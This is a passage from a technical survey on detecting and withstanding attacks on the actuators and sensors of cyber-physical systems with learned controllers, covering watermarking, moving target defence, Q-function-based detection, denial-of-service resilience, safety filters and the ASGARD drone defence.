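Moving target defence makes such changes continually and keeps them secret. A pseudo-random number generator chooses the plant's parameters from a starting value, the seed, which the defender's detector has and the attacker does not. *A Moving Target Defense for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems* presents several designs. One switches the plant between modes, which may reduce performance. The analysis of that design covers false sensor readings but not altered commands.

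Another design is meant for attackers who can alter every command and every reading. It attaches an extra system to the plant and leaves the plant itself unchanged. In the example, the defender could add and measure a quantity $x_3$ that follows $x_3 \leftarrow 0.5x_3 + c_t x_2$, where $c_t$ changes at random. Any attack that moves $x_2$ also moves $x_3$, and to hide this the attacker would have to falsify the reading of $x_3$ without knowing $c_t$. If the attacker cannot alter the readings, $c_t$ need not be secret, and $x_3$ is just an indirect measurement of $x_2$.

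This design suits a learned controller because the plant that the policy trained on does not change. However, it needs hardware, for which *Detecting Integrity Attacks on Control Systems using a Moving Target Approach* (2017) suggests electrical circuits with variable resistors or capacitors. The paper also warns that an attacker can learn the parameters if they stay the same for too long.

Weerakkody and colleagues simulated the defence on four connected water tanks, with four extra states and two extra sensors. The attacker added a constant voltage to the pump commands and subtracted its effect from the sensor readings. An attacker who knew the random parameters could change the water levels significantly without being detected, but one who knew only their probability distribution was detected even when the water levels had barely moved.

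### A secret signal in the command

Watermarking adds a small secret random signal $e_t$ to each command $u_t$ without changing the plant. The controller sends $u_t + e_t$ and checks whether the sensors show the effect of $e_t$. Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli introduced the idea in 2009 to catch replay attacks, in which the attacker records normal readings and plays them back while sending harmful inputs to the plant. In *TRUST Security Seminar*, Sinopoli compares this to intruders replaying recorded footage from a security camera. The replayed readings show the effect of an old watermark instead of the current one.

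Satchidanandan and Kumar (2016), in *Dynamic Watermarking*, extended watermarking to sensors that lie in any way they like. For a plant $x_{t+1} = ax_t + bu_t + n_t$, the actuator makes two checks on the readings it receives:

- After it subtracts the predicted effect of the command and the watermark, the remainder should have the variance of the noise, $\sigma_n^2$.
- After it subtracts only the effect of the ordinary command, the remainder should have variance $b^2\sigma_e^2 + \sigma_n^2$, where $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the watermark.

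A malicious sensor cannot separate the watermark from the noise, so a false reading that distorts one also distorts the other. Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that if the readings pass both checks in the long run, the average squared distortion is zero. They recommend repeating the checks over short windows because a sensor could still report false readings in rare bursts.

These schemes make different trust assumptions from those that fit an actuator attack. Mo and Sinopoli assume an attacker who falsifies sensor readings and adds inputs but cannot read the controller's commands or block the watermark. Satchidanandan and Kumar allow every sensor to report false readings but require a secure network and uncompromised actuators, which generate the watermark themselves. They can disconnect a sensor that reports false readings, but the slider cannot run without its motor. Against an attack on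 the motor, the controller has to generate the watermark and rely on the sensors.

The slider example shows how this reversed scheme works. The controller adds a watermark with variance 0.04 and multiplies each residual by the watermark it sent one step earlier. If the motor carries out the commands, the residual is $e_t + n_t$ and the product averages $\sigma_e^2 = 0.04$. If an attacker replaces the commands with ones that lack the watermark, the product averages zero. A single product has a standard deviation of about 0.115 in normal operation, so the two averages are three standard deviations apart after

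$$N = 9\left(2 + \frac{\sigma_n^2}{\sigma_e^2}\right) = 9\,(2 + 6.25) \approx 75$$

readings. This is a modest standard. An alarm set halfway between the averages would sound falsely in about 7% of windows and miss about 4% of replacements. To keep the threshold three standard deviations from both averages, the controller needs about 260 readings.

Watermarks are most useful against an attacker who has taken over a motor but has done nothing unusual yet. If the attacker copies the controller's ordinary command, the slider moves normally and the standard residual test detects nothing, but the watermark is missing. A watermark could also reveal that an emergency valve is stuck shut before anyone needs it, because it would move a working valve slightly during normal operation.

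| Attack on the slider | Average residual | Average product with the watermark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.04 |
| Replace each command with a copy that lacks the watermark | 0 | 0 |
| Weaken every command by 30% | 0 | 0.028 |
| Add 0.2 to every command | 0.2 | 0.04 |

Adding 0.2 to the command leaves the watermark intact, because $e_t$ is positive as often as negative and the extra products cancel out. The ordinary residual test detects this attack, as does the first of Satchidanandan and Kumar's checks if the sensor readings have not been falsified, but the secret signal does not help. Weakening the motor by 30% reduces the product only slightly, so detecting it takes more than 800 readings.

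An added error can also replace the command entirely. An attacker who knows the policy and the observation can compute the policy's command $u_t$, subtract it from the transmitted signal to find the watermark $e_t$, and add $e_t$ to any command they like. The watermark test then passes even though the attacker fully controls the motor.

Watermarks also fail against the zero-dynamics attack. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that an injected signal does not affect whether an undetectable attack exists, even if the attacker doesn't know the signal. In a linear plant, the readings are the sum of the response to the signal and the response to the attack, and the response to the attack stays at zero whatever the signal is. Weerakkody and colleagues turn to moving targets for this reason.

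### The cost of a watermark

A watermark moves the slider even when there is no attack. With the ordinary gain of 0.618, a variance of 0.04 raises the average cost per step from 0.40 to 0.51, a 26% increase. Halving the variance halves the increase to 13%, but the controller then needs 131 readings to separate the two averages by three standard deviations. Published examples report similar increases. Weerakkody and colleagues accepted a 30% increase to reveal a replay attack on the simulated tanks, and *Information Flow for Security in Control Systems* (2016) sized its watermark to raise the cost by 40%.

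In ordinary linear-quadratic control, the watermark does not change the best gain. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) notes that this makes the loss easy to calculate, and suggests that this is one reason most watermark research has stayed with linear plants. A neural policy has no similar rule, so the designer would have to measure the loss by experiment.

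Motor limits also weaken the signal. If the policy already sends the maximum command, a positive $e_t$ has no effect, and the average product falls from 0.04 to 0.02. The simulated cars that best resisted the targeted attack of Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues often sent extreme commands, so their policies would leave the least room for a watermark.

Some learned controllers may already have a watermark. A policy trained with PPO usually draws its commands from a probability distribution. If the controller records its random draws and keeps them secret, the detector can look for their effect in the sensor readings without adding any further disturbance.

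Engineers have tested these methods beyond small simulations, though mostly for conventional control. POWER magazine's *Security of Cyber-Physical Systems* reports tests of dynamic watermarking on automatic generation control, which balances supply and demand on a power grid, and on the electronics that connect small generators to it. *Time Constant* (2024) instead identifies an actuator by how it and the process respond as they change from one state to another. The researchers tested this fingerprint on data from a real water-treatment testbed and detected attacks in the live plant. The method is designed to resist injected commands and replayed readings, even from an insider.

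### A detector without a model

Watermarks and residual tests require a model of what a command should do. A Q-learning agent has no such model, only its estimated Q-function, $\hat Q$. In *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Rani and Franceschetti (2026) use this estimate to detect attacks. They presented an earlier version at the Learning for Dynamics and Control conference in 2023.

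Their method, Bellman deviation detection, calculates after every step

$$d = \hat Q(s,a) - \big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a')\big]$$

This is the temporal-difference error, calculated here as the old estimate minus the new one, which reverses the sign of the bracket in the Q-learning update. A single error may be large by chance, so the detector averages the errors separately for each pair of state and command. It ignores pairs that have occurred too rarely and raises an alarm if the absolute value of any remaining average exceeds a threshold.

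The alarm threshold depends on the accuracy of $\hat Q$. Let $\epsilon$ be an upper limit on its error for any state-action pair. With no attack, the first term in $d$ can be wrong by up to $\epsilon$ and the last by up to $\gamma\epsilon$, so each average settles within $(1+\gamma)\epsilon$ of zero. The threshold is therefore $(1+\gamma)\epsilon$, which is 0.95 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$.

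Rani and Franceschetti's attacker first watches the plant to learn how it behaves, then takes control of it and sends the agent a stream of invented states. If $P$ gives the true probabilities of the next state and $\hat P$ the attacker's imitation, the average for a pair shifts by

$$\sum_{s'} \big[P(s'\mid s,a) - \hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big]\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\big]$$

where $V^*$ is the best achievable value. The smallest size of this shift over all pairs is the minimum value drift, $\Phi_{\min}$. Errors in $\hat Q$ can hide up to $(1+\gamma)\epsilon$ of it, and what remains must still exceed the threshold, so the guarantee requires

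$$\Phi_{\min} > 2(1+\gamma)\epsilon$$

In the example, the drift must exceed 1.9. The condition is strict because it has to hold whichever pairs the policy visits. If the policy often visits one pair with a drift above 1.9, the alarm will eventually sound even if other pairs have no drift.

The attacker's actions on the motor do not affect this calculation, because the agent never sees the real plant. The test measures how well the attacker imitates the plant, so it cannot detect an attacker whose imitation is perfect.

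The only experiment is a simulated random walk over 11 positions, in which the agent can step left, step right or stay. The agent trained on five times as much data as the attacker, and the largest average exceeded the threshold only under attack. Further simulations, with 1,000 trials for each combination of training times, agreed with a theorem that the agent's training data must grow in proportion to the attacker's. But the constant of proportionality contains the factor $(1+\gamma)^2/(1-\gamma)^3$, which is about 9 for the experiment's $\gamma = 0.4$ and rises to 3,610 for $\gamma = 0.9$.

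### When only the commands are false

An attack on commands alone leaves the observations honest, so there is no forgery to detect. The calculation still works, with a different meaning. If the agent sends $a$ and the motor executes $\tilde a$, the next state follows $P(s' \mid s, \tilde a)$. Provided the reward reflects what the motor really did, the average for the pair shifts by

$$Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,\tilde a)$$

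where $Q^*$ is the true Q-function. This is the long-run reward that the altered command costs. In the first conveyor-belt example, a command worth 10 brought only 7.2 when an attack changed it from 0.5 to 0.7. The shift of 2.8 is above 1.9, so the detector would eventually sound the alarm.

The test therefore carries over in principle, under some conditions:

- The agent must have learned $\hat Q$ before the attack and must stop updating it. If learning continues, $\hat Q$ adapts to the altered commands and the errors shrink.
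- The attack must be frequent. If the attacker interferes in a fraction $\nu$ of the steps, the shift is only $\nu$ times as large. On the belt, an attacker who alters the command less than about 68% of the time falls outside the guarantee.
- The altered command must cost something straight away in expected value. The detector cannot notice a motor under the attacker's control that still executes good commands, whereas a watermark can.

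Attacks that stay below the threshold can still do serious damage. Suppose a machine earns a reward of 1 at every step, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ its value is 10, and an attacker reduces every reward to 0 without changing the state. The machine loses all its reward, but each step shifts the average by only 1. The theorem guarantees an alarm only if the largest error in $\hat Q$ is below 0.26, less than 3% of the machine's value. The alarm may still sound if the error is larger.

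This test also fails to detect the zero-dynamics attack if the agent observes only $x_1$ and its reward depends only on $x_1$. If strain in the shaft lowers the reward, however, the reward provides the missing measurement, and the temporal-difference errors grow with $x_2$.

Rani and Franceschetti leave deep networks and continuous states to future work. The method's two main requirements are hard to meet in those settings. First, it needs a separate average for each pair of state and command, but a robot arm almost never returns to exactly the same state with the same command. The detector could pool similar situations, though positive and negative errors might then cancel. Second, the method needs a limit $\epsilon$ on the error of $\hat Q$ for every pair. Rani and Franceschetti point out that an overestimate of $\epsilon$ is enough, but a network may be very inaccurate in states that were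 rare in training, and one such state raises the threshold for all the others.

If robust training produces a Q-function that assumes the worst permitted attack, that function will not match the rewards of normal operation and would produce large errors when nobody attacks. The worst-case method built on TD3 also trains an ordinary critic, which a detector would have to use instead.

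## Keeping control when an actuator is jammed or taken over

Detecting an attack does not restore the actuator, so the controller still has to run the plant with the commands that get through and the actuators that respond correctly. How well it can do this depends more on the plant and its hardware than on whether the policy is hand-designed or learned.

### Commands that never arrive

Take a plant whose error $x$ grows by a factor $a$ at every step unless a motor corrects it:

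$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + u_t + n_t$$

The noise $n_t$ has variance $\sigma^2$. The controller sends $u_t = -a x_t$, which cancels the whole error if it arrives. Suppose each command has a probability $p$ of getting lost, independently of the others, and the motor does nothing when no command arrives. The variance $v$ of the error then follows

$$v_{t+1} = p\,a^2 v_t + \sigma^2$$

The variance of the plant's error stays bounded only if $p\,a^2$ is below 1, where $p$ is the probability that a command is lost and $a$ is the factor by which the error is multiplied at each step without control. For $a = 1.5$, the plant can therefore lose up to 44% of its commands. The variance settles at about $1.8\sigma^2$ if a fifth of the commands are lost and at $10\sigma^2$ if two fifths are, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise added at each step. If half are lost, the variance grows by at least 12.5%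 at every step. A plant with $a$ below 1 has no such limit, because its errors die out without any control.

In *Foundations of Control and Estimation over Lossy Networks*, Schenato, Sinopoli and colleagues (2007) prove that even the best possible controller fails at the same limit, so a learned policy cannot do better. The proof assumes that the drive applies zero when a command is missing. A drive that stored planned commands might do better for a while.

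When one motor has to control several growing errors, the share of commands it can lose depends on the product of their growth factors. One of the paper's examples is a two-link robot arm that balances upright with a motor only at its first joint. Its two growing errors increase by factors of 1.061 and 1.033 every 5 milliseconds. By the paper's formula, the arm could stay balanced while losing up to $1/(1.061 \times 1.033)^2$, or 83%, of its commands at random. But if a jammer blocks every command for half a second, the larger factor applies 100 times, and the linear model predicts that the error will grow about 370-fold, by which point a real arm would have fallen over.

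The drive's response to a missing command also matters. Schenato and colleagues simulated a plant with $a = 1.2$ that lost half its commands, and averaged 10,000 runs for each setting. Applying zero gave a lower cost than repeating the last command, and that cost depended less on the exact gain. A single step shows why. With an error of 2 and a gain of 1.02, the controller sends −2.04 and the error falls to 0.36. If the next command is lost, applying zero lets the error grow to 0.43, while repeating −2.04 pushes it to −1.61. Schenato and colleagues caution that this is only one example. Zero would be a poor choice for a drone's rotor, which has to keep turning to hold the drone up.

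Moving the controller next to the actuator removes the command link. In the robot arm simulation, this clearly outperformed a remote controller, because nothing can make up for a missing command the way a filter can make up for missing readings. A learned policy small enough to run in the motor drive would have the same advantage, but it would offer no protection if the attacker controlled the drive.

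### Knowing which commands arrived

An acknowledgement is a short message from the receiver confirming that a command arrived. With acknowledgements, the controller can use the commands the motor received to estimate the plant's state. Without them, a large command makes the state very uncertain, because the plant may have moved a long way or not at all. The best controller then has to weigh the benefit of each correction against the uncertainty it adds, and its commands are generally no longer a linear function of the estimated state. Garone, Sinopoli and Casavola show in *LQG Control Over Lossy TCP-like Networks With Probabilistic Packet Acknowledgements* that losing only some of the acknowledgements is enough to cause this nonlinearity.

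If an exact reading of the state arrives at every step, the missing acknowledgements do not change the fraction of commands the plant can lose, because the next reading shows whether the plant responded to the last command. When readings also get lost, that fraction is lower without acknowledgements. For example, if 70% of readings arrive, the plant with $a = 1.5$ tolerates losing 44% of its commands with acknowledgements but only 27% without them, according to the condition that Schenato and colleagues derive.

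A learning agent can also use acknowledgements to correct its record of which commands took effect, as long as the attacker cannot forge or block the acknowledgements. An acknowledgement shows that a command arrived but, unlike a meter on the motor, does not show whether the motor carried it out.

### A jammer who chooses the moment

A real jammer need not interfere at random. De Persis and Tesi (2013), in *Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service*, make no assumption about when the jamming happens. They limit only its total duration up to time $t$:

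$$\text{jammed time} \le \kappa + \frac{t}{\tau}$$

Here $1/\tau$ is the long-run fraction of time the attacker can jam, and $\kappa$ allows for an extra burst. Jamming blocks both sensor readings and commands, and the actuator repeats the last command it received. The controller sends an update whenever the state has moved too far from the last one transmitted. If it receives no acknowledgement, it keeps resending until the jamming stops.

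Errors shrink while messages get through and may grow while they don't. Let $\lambda$ be the rate at which they shrink under continuous control, $\epsilon$ the part of that rate lost by updating only now and then, and $\rho$ a deliberately high estimate of the rate of growth during jamming. The paper proves that the plant remains stable if

$$\frac{1}{\tau} < \frac{\lambda - \epsilon}{\lambda + \rho}$$

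For example, take $\dot x = x + u$ with the controller $u = -2x$, which sends an update when the state has changed by 10%. The paper's formulas give $\lambda = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.2$ and $\rho = 4.24$, so the plant tolerates jamming for up to 15% of the time. This limit is cautious for short interruptions. If the jamming starts just after an update, the actuator repeats the last command, which reduces the error at first. The error is still smaller than at the start after one second, but after three seconds it is 18 times its starting size.

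The guarantee has two weaknesses. If $\kappa$ is 1 second, the guarantee allows the error to reach 188 times its starting value before shrinking, and no real motor could correct an error that large. The limit on jamming is also measured from the start of operation, so after 200 seconds without jamming, the jammer could block everything for the next 30. The theorem still holds in this case because the model has no noise, so the error has almost vanished by the time the jamming begins. On a real plant, noise would leave an error large enough to grow out of control.

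*Input-to-state stabilizing control under denial-of-service* (De Persis and Tesi, 2015) covers plants with disturbances and limits both how often jamming may start and how long it lasts. The limit on frequency matters because a controller can only send messages at certain moments. If it tries every 0.1 seconds, an attacker who jams for a millisecond at each attempt blocks every message while jamming only 1% of the time. *Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service* (2016), a paper on robust design, even allows a jam to be a single pulse of zero length, which a limit on duration would not restrict. *Characterization of full-scale denial-of-service* (2023) uses the same two limits.

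An attacker does not have to respect these limits. *Finite-Time Stability Under Denial of Service* (2020) justifies them by citing countermeasures that reduce the length and frequency of jamming. The control theory then shows how effective those countermeasures need to be.

In the 2013 paper, the designer can choose the controller by any suitable method, because the protection comes from the timing of the updates. The controller could in principle be a learned policy, but the designer would need to know how fast errors shrink under that policy and how fast they grow when its commands are out of date. *On Resilient Control of Nonlinear Systems under Denial-of-Service* (De Persis and Tesi, 2014) extends the approach to nonlinear plants. Such an analysis needs stability guarantees that ordinary training does not provide.

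### Learned controllers under denial of service

Garcés, Rojas and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, compared learned controllers under false-data and denial-of-service attacks. Their plant has one state, which moves gradually towards a level set by the command, at a varying speed. The agents tuned other controllers, which sent the commands to the plant. Some agents adjusted the three gains of a PID controller, the most common kind in industry, which responds to the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. Others adjusted the weights of a model predictive controller, which replans its commands at every step.

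The group trained each type of agent with PPO and with DDPG, using four reward functions for tracking a target. All four also penalised large or abrupt commands. In the table, $e$ is the tracking error and $I$ is its accumulated total.

| Reward | What it encourages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: penalty proportional to the size of $e$ | Smaller errors | Least adaptive, slower recovery |
| Exponential: penalty grows exponentially with the size of $e$ | Avoiding large errors above all | Second most resilient |
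| Progressive: reward for each reduction in $e^2$ | Fast reduction of the error | Fast learning, less resilient |
| Lyapunov: reward for each reduction in $e^2 + \lambda_I I^2$ | Reducing current and accumulated error together | Most resilient |

PPO gave more consistent results than DDPG. The predictive controllers were more resilient than the PID controllers but took longer to train. No single combination was the most resilient, was the most accurate and needed the least computation.

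The gap between the progressive and Lyapunov rewards plausibly arises because the progressive rewards, ignoring discounting, add up over an episode to the difference between the first and last squared errors. An agent can therefore let the error rise during an attack and lose no total reward if it recovers by the end. The Lyapunov reward also counts the accumulated error, which still reflects the attack after the agent recovers.

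The comparison provides little evidence about attacks on actuators, because every attack targeted the measurements. The denial-of-service attack froze the reading the controller received, but the controller's commands still reached the plant. The plant is also stable without control, so even a long interruption cannot destabilize it.

One of the resilience scores is hard to interpret too. It is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error after recovery to that before the attack, with negative values set to zero. A controller that returns exactly to its earlier performance scores 0, and one that performed badly before the attack can score well by improving afterwards. Garcés and colleagues describe a score between 0 and 1 as partial recovery with a larger error than before the attack, but their formula gives such a score only when the error is smaller.

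### Actuators that work for the attacker

An attacker who captures a motor can use it against the controller, whereas a jammed motor just stops helping. In July 2021, a software failure fired the thrusters of the Nauka module after it docked with the International Space Station. The station lost control of its orientation for 45 minutes. Other thrusters pushed against Nauka's until the module ran out of fuel. This was an accident, but the controller would have faced the same problem if an attacker had fired the thrusters.

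Bouvier and Ornik (2022), in *Resilience of Linear Systems to Partial Loss of Control Authority*, use the incident to introduce their theory. The plant follows

$$\dot x = Ax + Bu + Cw$$

where $u$ contains the commands to the actuators that still obey and $w$ the output of those that don't. This looks like the H-infinity game, but here the attacker pays nothing for pushing and can use each captured actuator's full range. The question is whether the controller can reach its target whatever the captured actuators do.

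Keeping control depends on how much movement remains after the controller cancels the attacker's worst push. Suppose the slider on its rail has three identical motors, each of which can move it by up to 1 unit per step in either direction, so together they can move it by 3. If an attacker captures one motor and runs it at full strength in the wrong direction, the other two must use 1 of their 2 units to cancel it, which leaves 1 unit to move the slider. Every journey may then take three times as long.

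| Motors | Movement the controller can guarantee per step |
|---|---|
| Three obey | 3 |
| Two obey, one is dead | 2 |
| Two obey, one is stuck at full power | 1 against the stuck motor, 3 with it |
| Two obey, the attacker controls one | 1 |
| One obeys, the attacker controls one | 0: the controller can cancel each push but cannot correct an existing error |
| One obeys, the attacker controls two | None: the attacker can push the slider anywhere |

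Bouvier and Ornik assume that sensors monitor every actuator in real time, including the captured ones, so that the controller can respond to each push as it happens. The slider doesn't need such sensors if its position readings are accurate. Two motors still under the controller's command can correct the measured error at each step, which limits the attacker to keeping the slider at most 1 unit off target. The controller would need immediate readings of each push to hold the slider exactly on target.

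Bouvier and Ornik show that, even if the actuators still under the controller's command can outpush the captured ones in every direction, the controller can bring a linear plant back to rest from any starting state only if none of the plant's errors grows exponentially without control. For $\dot x = x + u + w$, where the controller's push $u$ has magnitude at most 2 and the attacker's push $w$ at most 1, the net push is 1, so the controller can correct only errors smaller than 1. Before the capture, it could correct errors up to 3. A policy that learned to operate with errors around 2 was safe when it commanded all the actuators, but it would lose control of the plant as soon as an attacker captured one of them.

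### A fighter jet and an office

Losing control of an actuator that dominates one kind of movement is dangerous. *Designing Resilient Linear Driftless Systems* (2020) considers four control surfaces in a model of a fighter jet: the canard (a small forward wing), two elevons on the main wings, and the rudder. The rudder's effect on turning left or right is 0.88, while each elevon can contribute only 0.28. The two elevons together are too weak to counteract the rudder, so the jet cannot withstand its takeover. The canard is the only one of the four surfaces whose takeover the jet can withstand.

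The 2022 paper uses a fuller model that includes thrust vectoring, which steers the jet by redirecting its engine exhaust. In this model, the actuators still under control can cancel the effect of any single actuator that is taken over, except the two that control thrust vectoring. Because the modeled jet is unstable, cancelling that effect is enough to keep control only near its normal flight condition. Bouvier and Ornik calculate that with one of the right elevons taken over, the jet could still change its roll rate by up to 1.2 radians per second within 0.2 seconds.

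The paper's other example is an office with three rooms, where the controller can use a central heating and cooling unit, the doors and windows, and the sun's heat. The rooms start 0.7 to 0.9°C too warm. In normal operation, they can all reach the target temperature in 42.5 seconds. If a worker takes over the door and window in one room and uses them in the worst way, reaching the target takes 110.5 seconds, 2.6 times as long. If a worker takes over the central unit, which affects all three rooms, it takes 4.7 times as long as normal. From other starting temperatures, it could take up to 6 times as long as normal when the door and window are taken over, and up to 10 times as long for the central unit.

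These results come from linear models and computed controls, without a learned policy. The proof depends on a theorem for linear plants, and Bouvier and Ornik identify extending that theorem as the main obstacle to a nonlinear theory. *Approximate Energetic Resilience of Nonlinear Systems under Partial Loss of Control Authority* (2025) continues this work with approximations for nonlinear plants.

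### Fault-tolerant control and reallocation

Engineers have long designed machines to keep working when actuators break. Fault-tolerant control either uses one controller that can handle the expected faults or detects a fault and switches to a suitable controller. If the machine has spare actuators, it can also redistribute the work. The controller calculates the total force needed, and a separate program called an allocator divides it among the actuators.

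Suppose the slider needs a total push of 0.9. With three healthy motors, the allocator sends 0.3 to each. If one motor dies, the allocator sends 0.45 to each of the other two. If that motor instead pushes at −1, the other two have to supply 1.9, or 0.95 each. A total push of 1.2 would then require 2.2 from them, which is more than they can deliver.

This arrangement could suit a learned policy that outputs the total push, because a change in the allocation would leave the policy's task the same. The policy would not need retraining as long as its commands stayed within what the remaining motors could supply. But the allocator needs information about which motor has failed and what that motor is doing, as well as a secure link to the others.

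According to Bouvier and Ornik, existing fault-tolerant theory usually covers actuators that lock in place or weaken, and does not cover those that can produce any output in their range. Robust control requires the unwanted inputs to be much smaller than the controller's. Adaptive control, which estimates unknown features of the plant during operation, may not have time to learn an unwanted input that keeps changing. None of these methods can make up for a lack of strength in the actuators still under control.

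The legged robots in Ayabe and colleagues' work faced only the milder faults, since their motors still followed the direction of each command. A test of motor takeover would need an adversary with full control of one motor. The designer should first check that the remaining motors can do the task. Without this check, a failure could mean either that the policy learned badly or that no policy could have succeeded.

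### Recovery by another route

Some actuators only switch on or off, so they have no strength to compare. Engineers model machines with such actuators as discrete event systems, which move between a finite number of states when events occur, such as a gripper picking up a part. A supervisor controls the machine by disabling events that would lead to an unsafe state.

*Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* (Oliveira, Tavakkoli Anbarani and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can re-enable events that the supervisor has disabled. Its example is a small factory testbed that sorts red and blue parts. A conveyor belt carries each part past two pneumatic cylinders, which push red parts off at position 1 and blue parts off at position 2. A gripper then puts the parts into storage.

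After an attack, the supervisor must bring the machine to a robust region, a set of states in which the attacker cannot trigger any vulnerable actuator. In the factory, this means sending every part to be sorted by hand, so that no part goes near a compromised cylinder. The path to the robust region must avoid every state that is unsafe or open to another attack, even if events outside the supervisor's control occur.

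Recovery always works if the attacker controls only cylinder 1. If cylinder 1 wrongly pushes off a blue part, the gripper sends the part for manual sorting. If it fires after the part has moved to position 2, cylinder 2 can still push the part off and the gripper can store it as usual. Recovery also works if the attacker controls only cylinder 2.

If both cylinders are vulnerable, the guarantee fails. Suppose a red part reaches position 1 and the attacker fires cylinder 2. Recovery then requires cylinder 1, which the attacker can also fire. The supervisor can still stop the gripper from storing a part in the wrong place, so the factory stays safe, but it has no guaranteed way to resume work.

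The method may be too strict here. It forbids any route through a state where an attack is possible, which rules out using cylinder 1. But the attacker in this model can fire a cylinder and cannot block one, so using cylinder 1 might still succeed. The restriction would be fully justified if the attacker could also block the cylinders.

Oliveira and colleagues do not assume that the attacker has been removed, so their recovery method is more useful than a simple restart. They do assume that the supervisor detects each attack when it occurs, and they calculate the supervisor from a model of the factory. They did not test a learned policy, but an agent could work under such a supervisor if it chose only from the events the supervisor allows.

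### Safety filters

A safety filter checks each command and changes it if it would lead to danger. This makes it attractive for a learned policy, because the filter can be much simpler than the neural network it supervises. One common design uses a control barrier function $h(x)$, which is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of danger. The filter picks the command closest to the policy's that satisfies

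$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(x_t)$$

where $\eta$ is between 0 and 1. The plant may approach the edge, but each step can use up only a fraction $\eta$ of the remaining distance.

Suppose the slider must not pass position 1, where the rail ends. With $h(x) = 1 - x$ and $\eta = 0.5$, the command must be at most half the distance to the end. At position 0.8, the policy sends 0.5 and the filter reduces it to 0.1, so the slider stops at 0.9. If an attacker adds 0.3 after the filter, the slider goes to 1.2 and leaves the rail, even though the filter's output was safe.

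A designer who knows that the attacker can add at most 0.3 can subtract 0.3 from the permitted command. At position 0.8 the filter then sends −0.2, and the slider cannot go beyond 0.9. The drawback is that this filter pushes the slider back whenever it is beyond 0.4, even when nobody attacks. The motor must also be strong enough to counter the attack. At the end of the rail, the filter has to send −0.3 or less, and no command would be safe if the attacker could add more than the motor's full reverse push.

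If the attacker replaces the command, the margin is useless on a slider with one motor. If the slider has three motors and the attacker captures one, a filter on the other two can treat the captured motor as an added push of up to 1. Those two motors can push back with a combined 2, which is enough for the filter to keep the slider on the rail.

The designer could also put the filter in the motor drive, after the link that the attacker can reach. An attacker who replaced the policy's 0.5 with 1 would then achieve nothing, because the filter would reduce both to 0.1. This filter would need its own trustworthy position reading. It would also need a fallback command for when a jammer blocks the policy's, because an unstable plant can become unsafe when its motor does nothing. An attacker who controls the drive can bypass this filter as well.

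## ASGARD: correcting a drone's commands in flight

A safety filter blocks dangerous commands, but it lets through an altered command that sends a drone safely in the wrong direction. In *ASGARD*, Salehi and Pattabiraman (September 2026) place a small neural network between a learned drone controller and its motors to try to restore the command the controller originally sent. In simulation, drones with this defence completed 95% of their missions when an attacker altered one of their four commands, compared with about 40% for a plain learned controller.

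### Where the attacker acts

The drone has four rotors and flies to waypoints. At every step, the policy outputs four numbers: pitch for forward and backward movement, roll for sideways movement, thrust for climbing and descending, and gain, which scales the drone's overall speed. Because these numbers change each time, the onboard computer has to keep them in writable memory. The attacker exploits a software flaw to change them there after the policy writes them.

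ASGARD's correcting network, called the monitor, comes next in the chain:

$$\text{policy} \to a_t \to \text{attacker} \to a'_t = a_t + b_t \to \text{monitor} \to \tilde a_t \to \text{motors}$$

The attacker chooses the bias $b_t$ and can apply it to one command or all four. The monitor receives $a'_t$ and outputs $\tilde a_t$, which the motors execute. The threat model excludes false sensor readings and attacks on the ground station. It also assumes the attacker cannot modify the neural networks, because they are stored in read-only memory.

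### A teacher that knows about the attack

ASGARD builds on *ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a defence against false sensor readings developed in the same laboratory at the University of British Columbia. *ARMOR* trains a drone controller in two phases. A "teacher" first learns with information that only a simulator can provide, and a "student" then learns to work without it. Salehi and Pattabiraman keep this two-phase training and add the monitor.

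The teacher has four parts:

- The encoder is a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input so that another network can rebuild it. It compresses the drone's state and the details of the attack, such as the targeted command and the size and duration of the bias, into 15 numbers called the latent.
- The policy, trained with PPO, turns the latent into the four commands.
- A prediction network estimates from the latent which state the drone should reach next if nobody interferes.
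- The monitor is a small network that takes the latent, the received commands and the predicted state, and outputs corrected commands.

Training mixes attacked and unattacked steps, and the monitor learns to output the policy's original commands in both cases. The simulated drone executes the monitor's output, so the policy learns to fly with the monitor's errors.

### A student that does not

On a real drone, nobody supplies the details of the attack. The student encoder is therefore a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one step to the next. It receives the last 80 physical states and, although the paper's abstract doesn't mention them, the commands the drone executed. It learns to reproduce the teacher's latent $\bar l_t$ with its own latent $l_t$ by minimising

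$$\|l_t - \bar l_t\|^2 + \|\pi(l_t) - \pi(\bar l_t)\|^2$$

plus a penalty for misidentifying the type of attack. The second term penalises errors in the latent that change the policy's commands. A student monitor learns to reproduce the teacher monitor's corrections, and the policy $\pi$ stays the same.

### How the monitor can correct an attack it cannot see

Suppose the policy sends a roll command of 0.5 and the attacker changes it to 0.9. The teacher has access to the bias, 0.4, and can subtract it. The student can't rely on this method, because if the monitor restores 0.5 at every step, the recorded states and executed commands show no trace of the attack.

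However, the policy computed the command 0.5 from the latent, which the monitor also receives. The monitor can therefore learn which command belongs to each latent without estimating the bias. The predicted next state may make this easier to learn, but it adds no information, because the prediction network also computes it from the latent.

A simplified model shows how much the monitor should rely on the command it receives. Let its output be a weighted average,

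$$\tilde a_t = w\,a'_t + (1-w)\,\hat a_t$$

where $\hat a_t$ is its own estimate of the command, with a typical error of 0.05. Suppose an attacker alters half the training steps, with a typical bias of 0.5. The weight that minimises the mean squared error is

$$w = \frac{0.05^2}{0.05^2 + 0.5 \times 0.5^2} \approx 0.02$$

A bias of 0.4 then shifts the executed command by only 0.008. But the monitor also replaces correct commands with its own estimates, which introduces an error of about 0.05 even when nobody attacks. If training never includes attacks on a particular command, the best weight for that command is 1, and the monitor copies whatever it receives.

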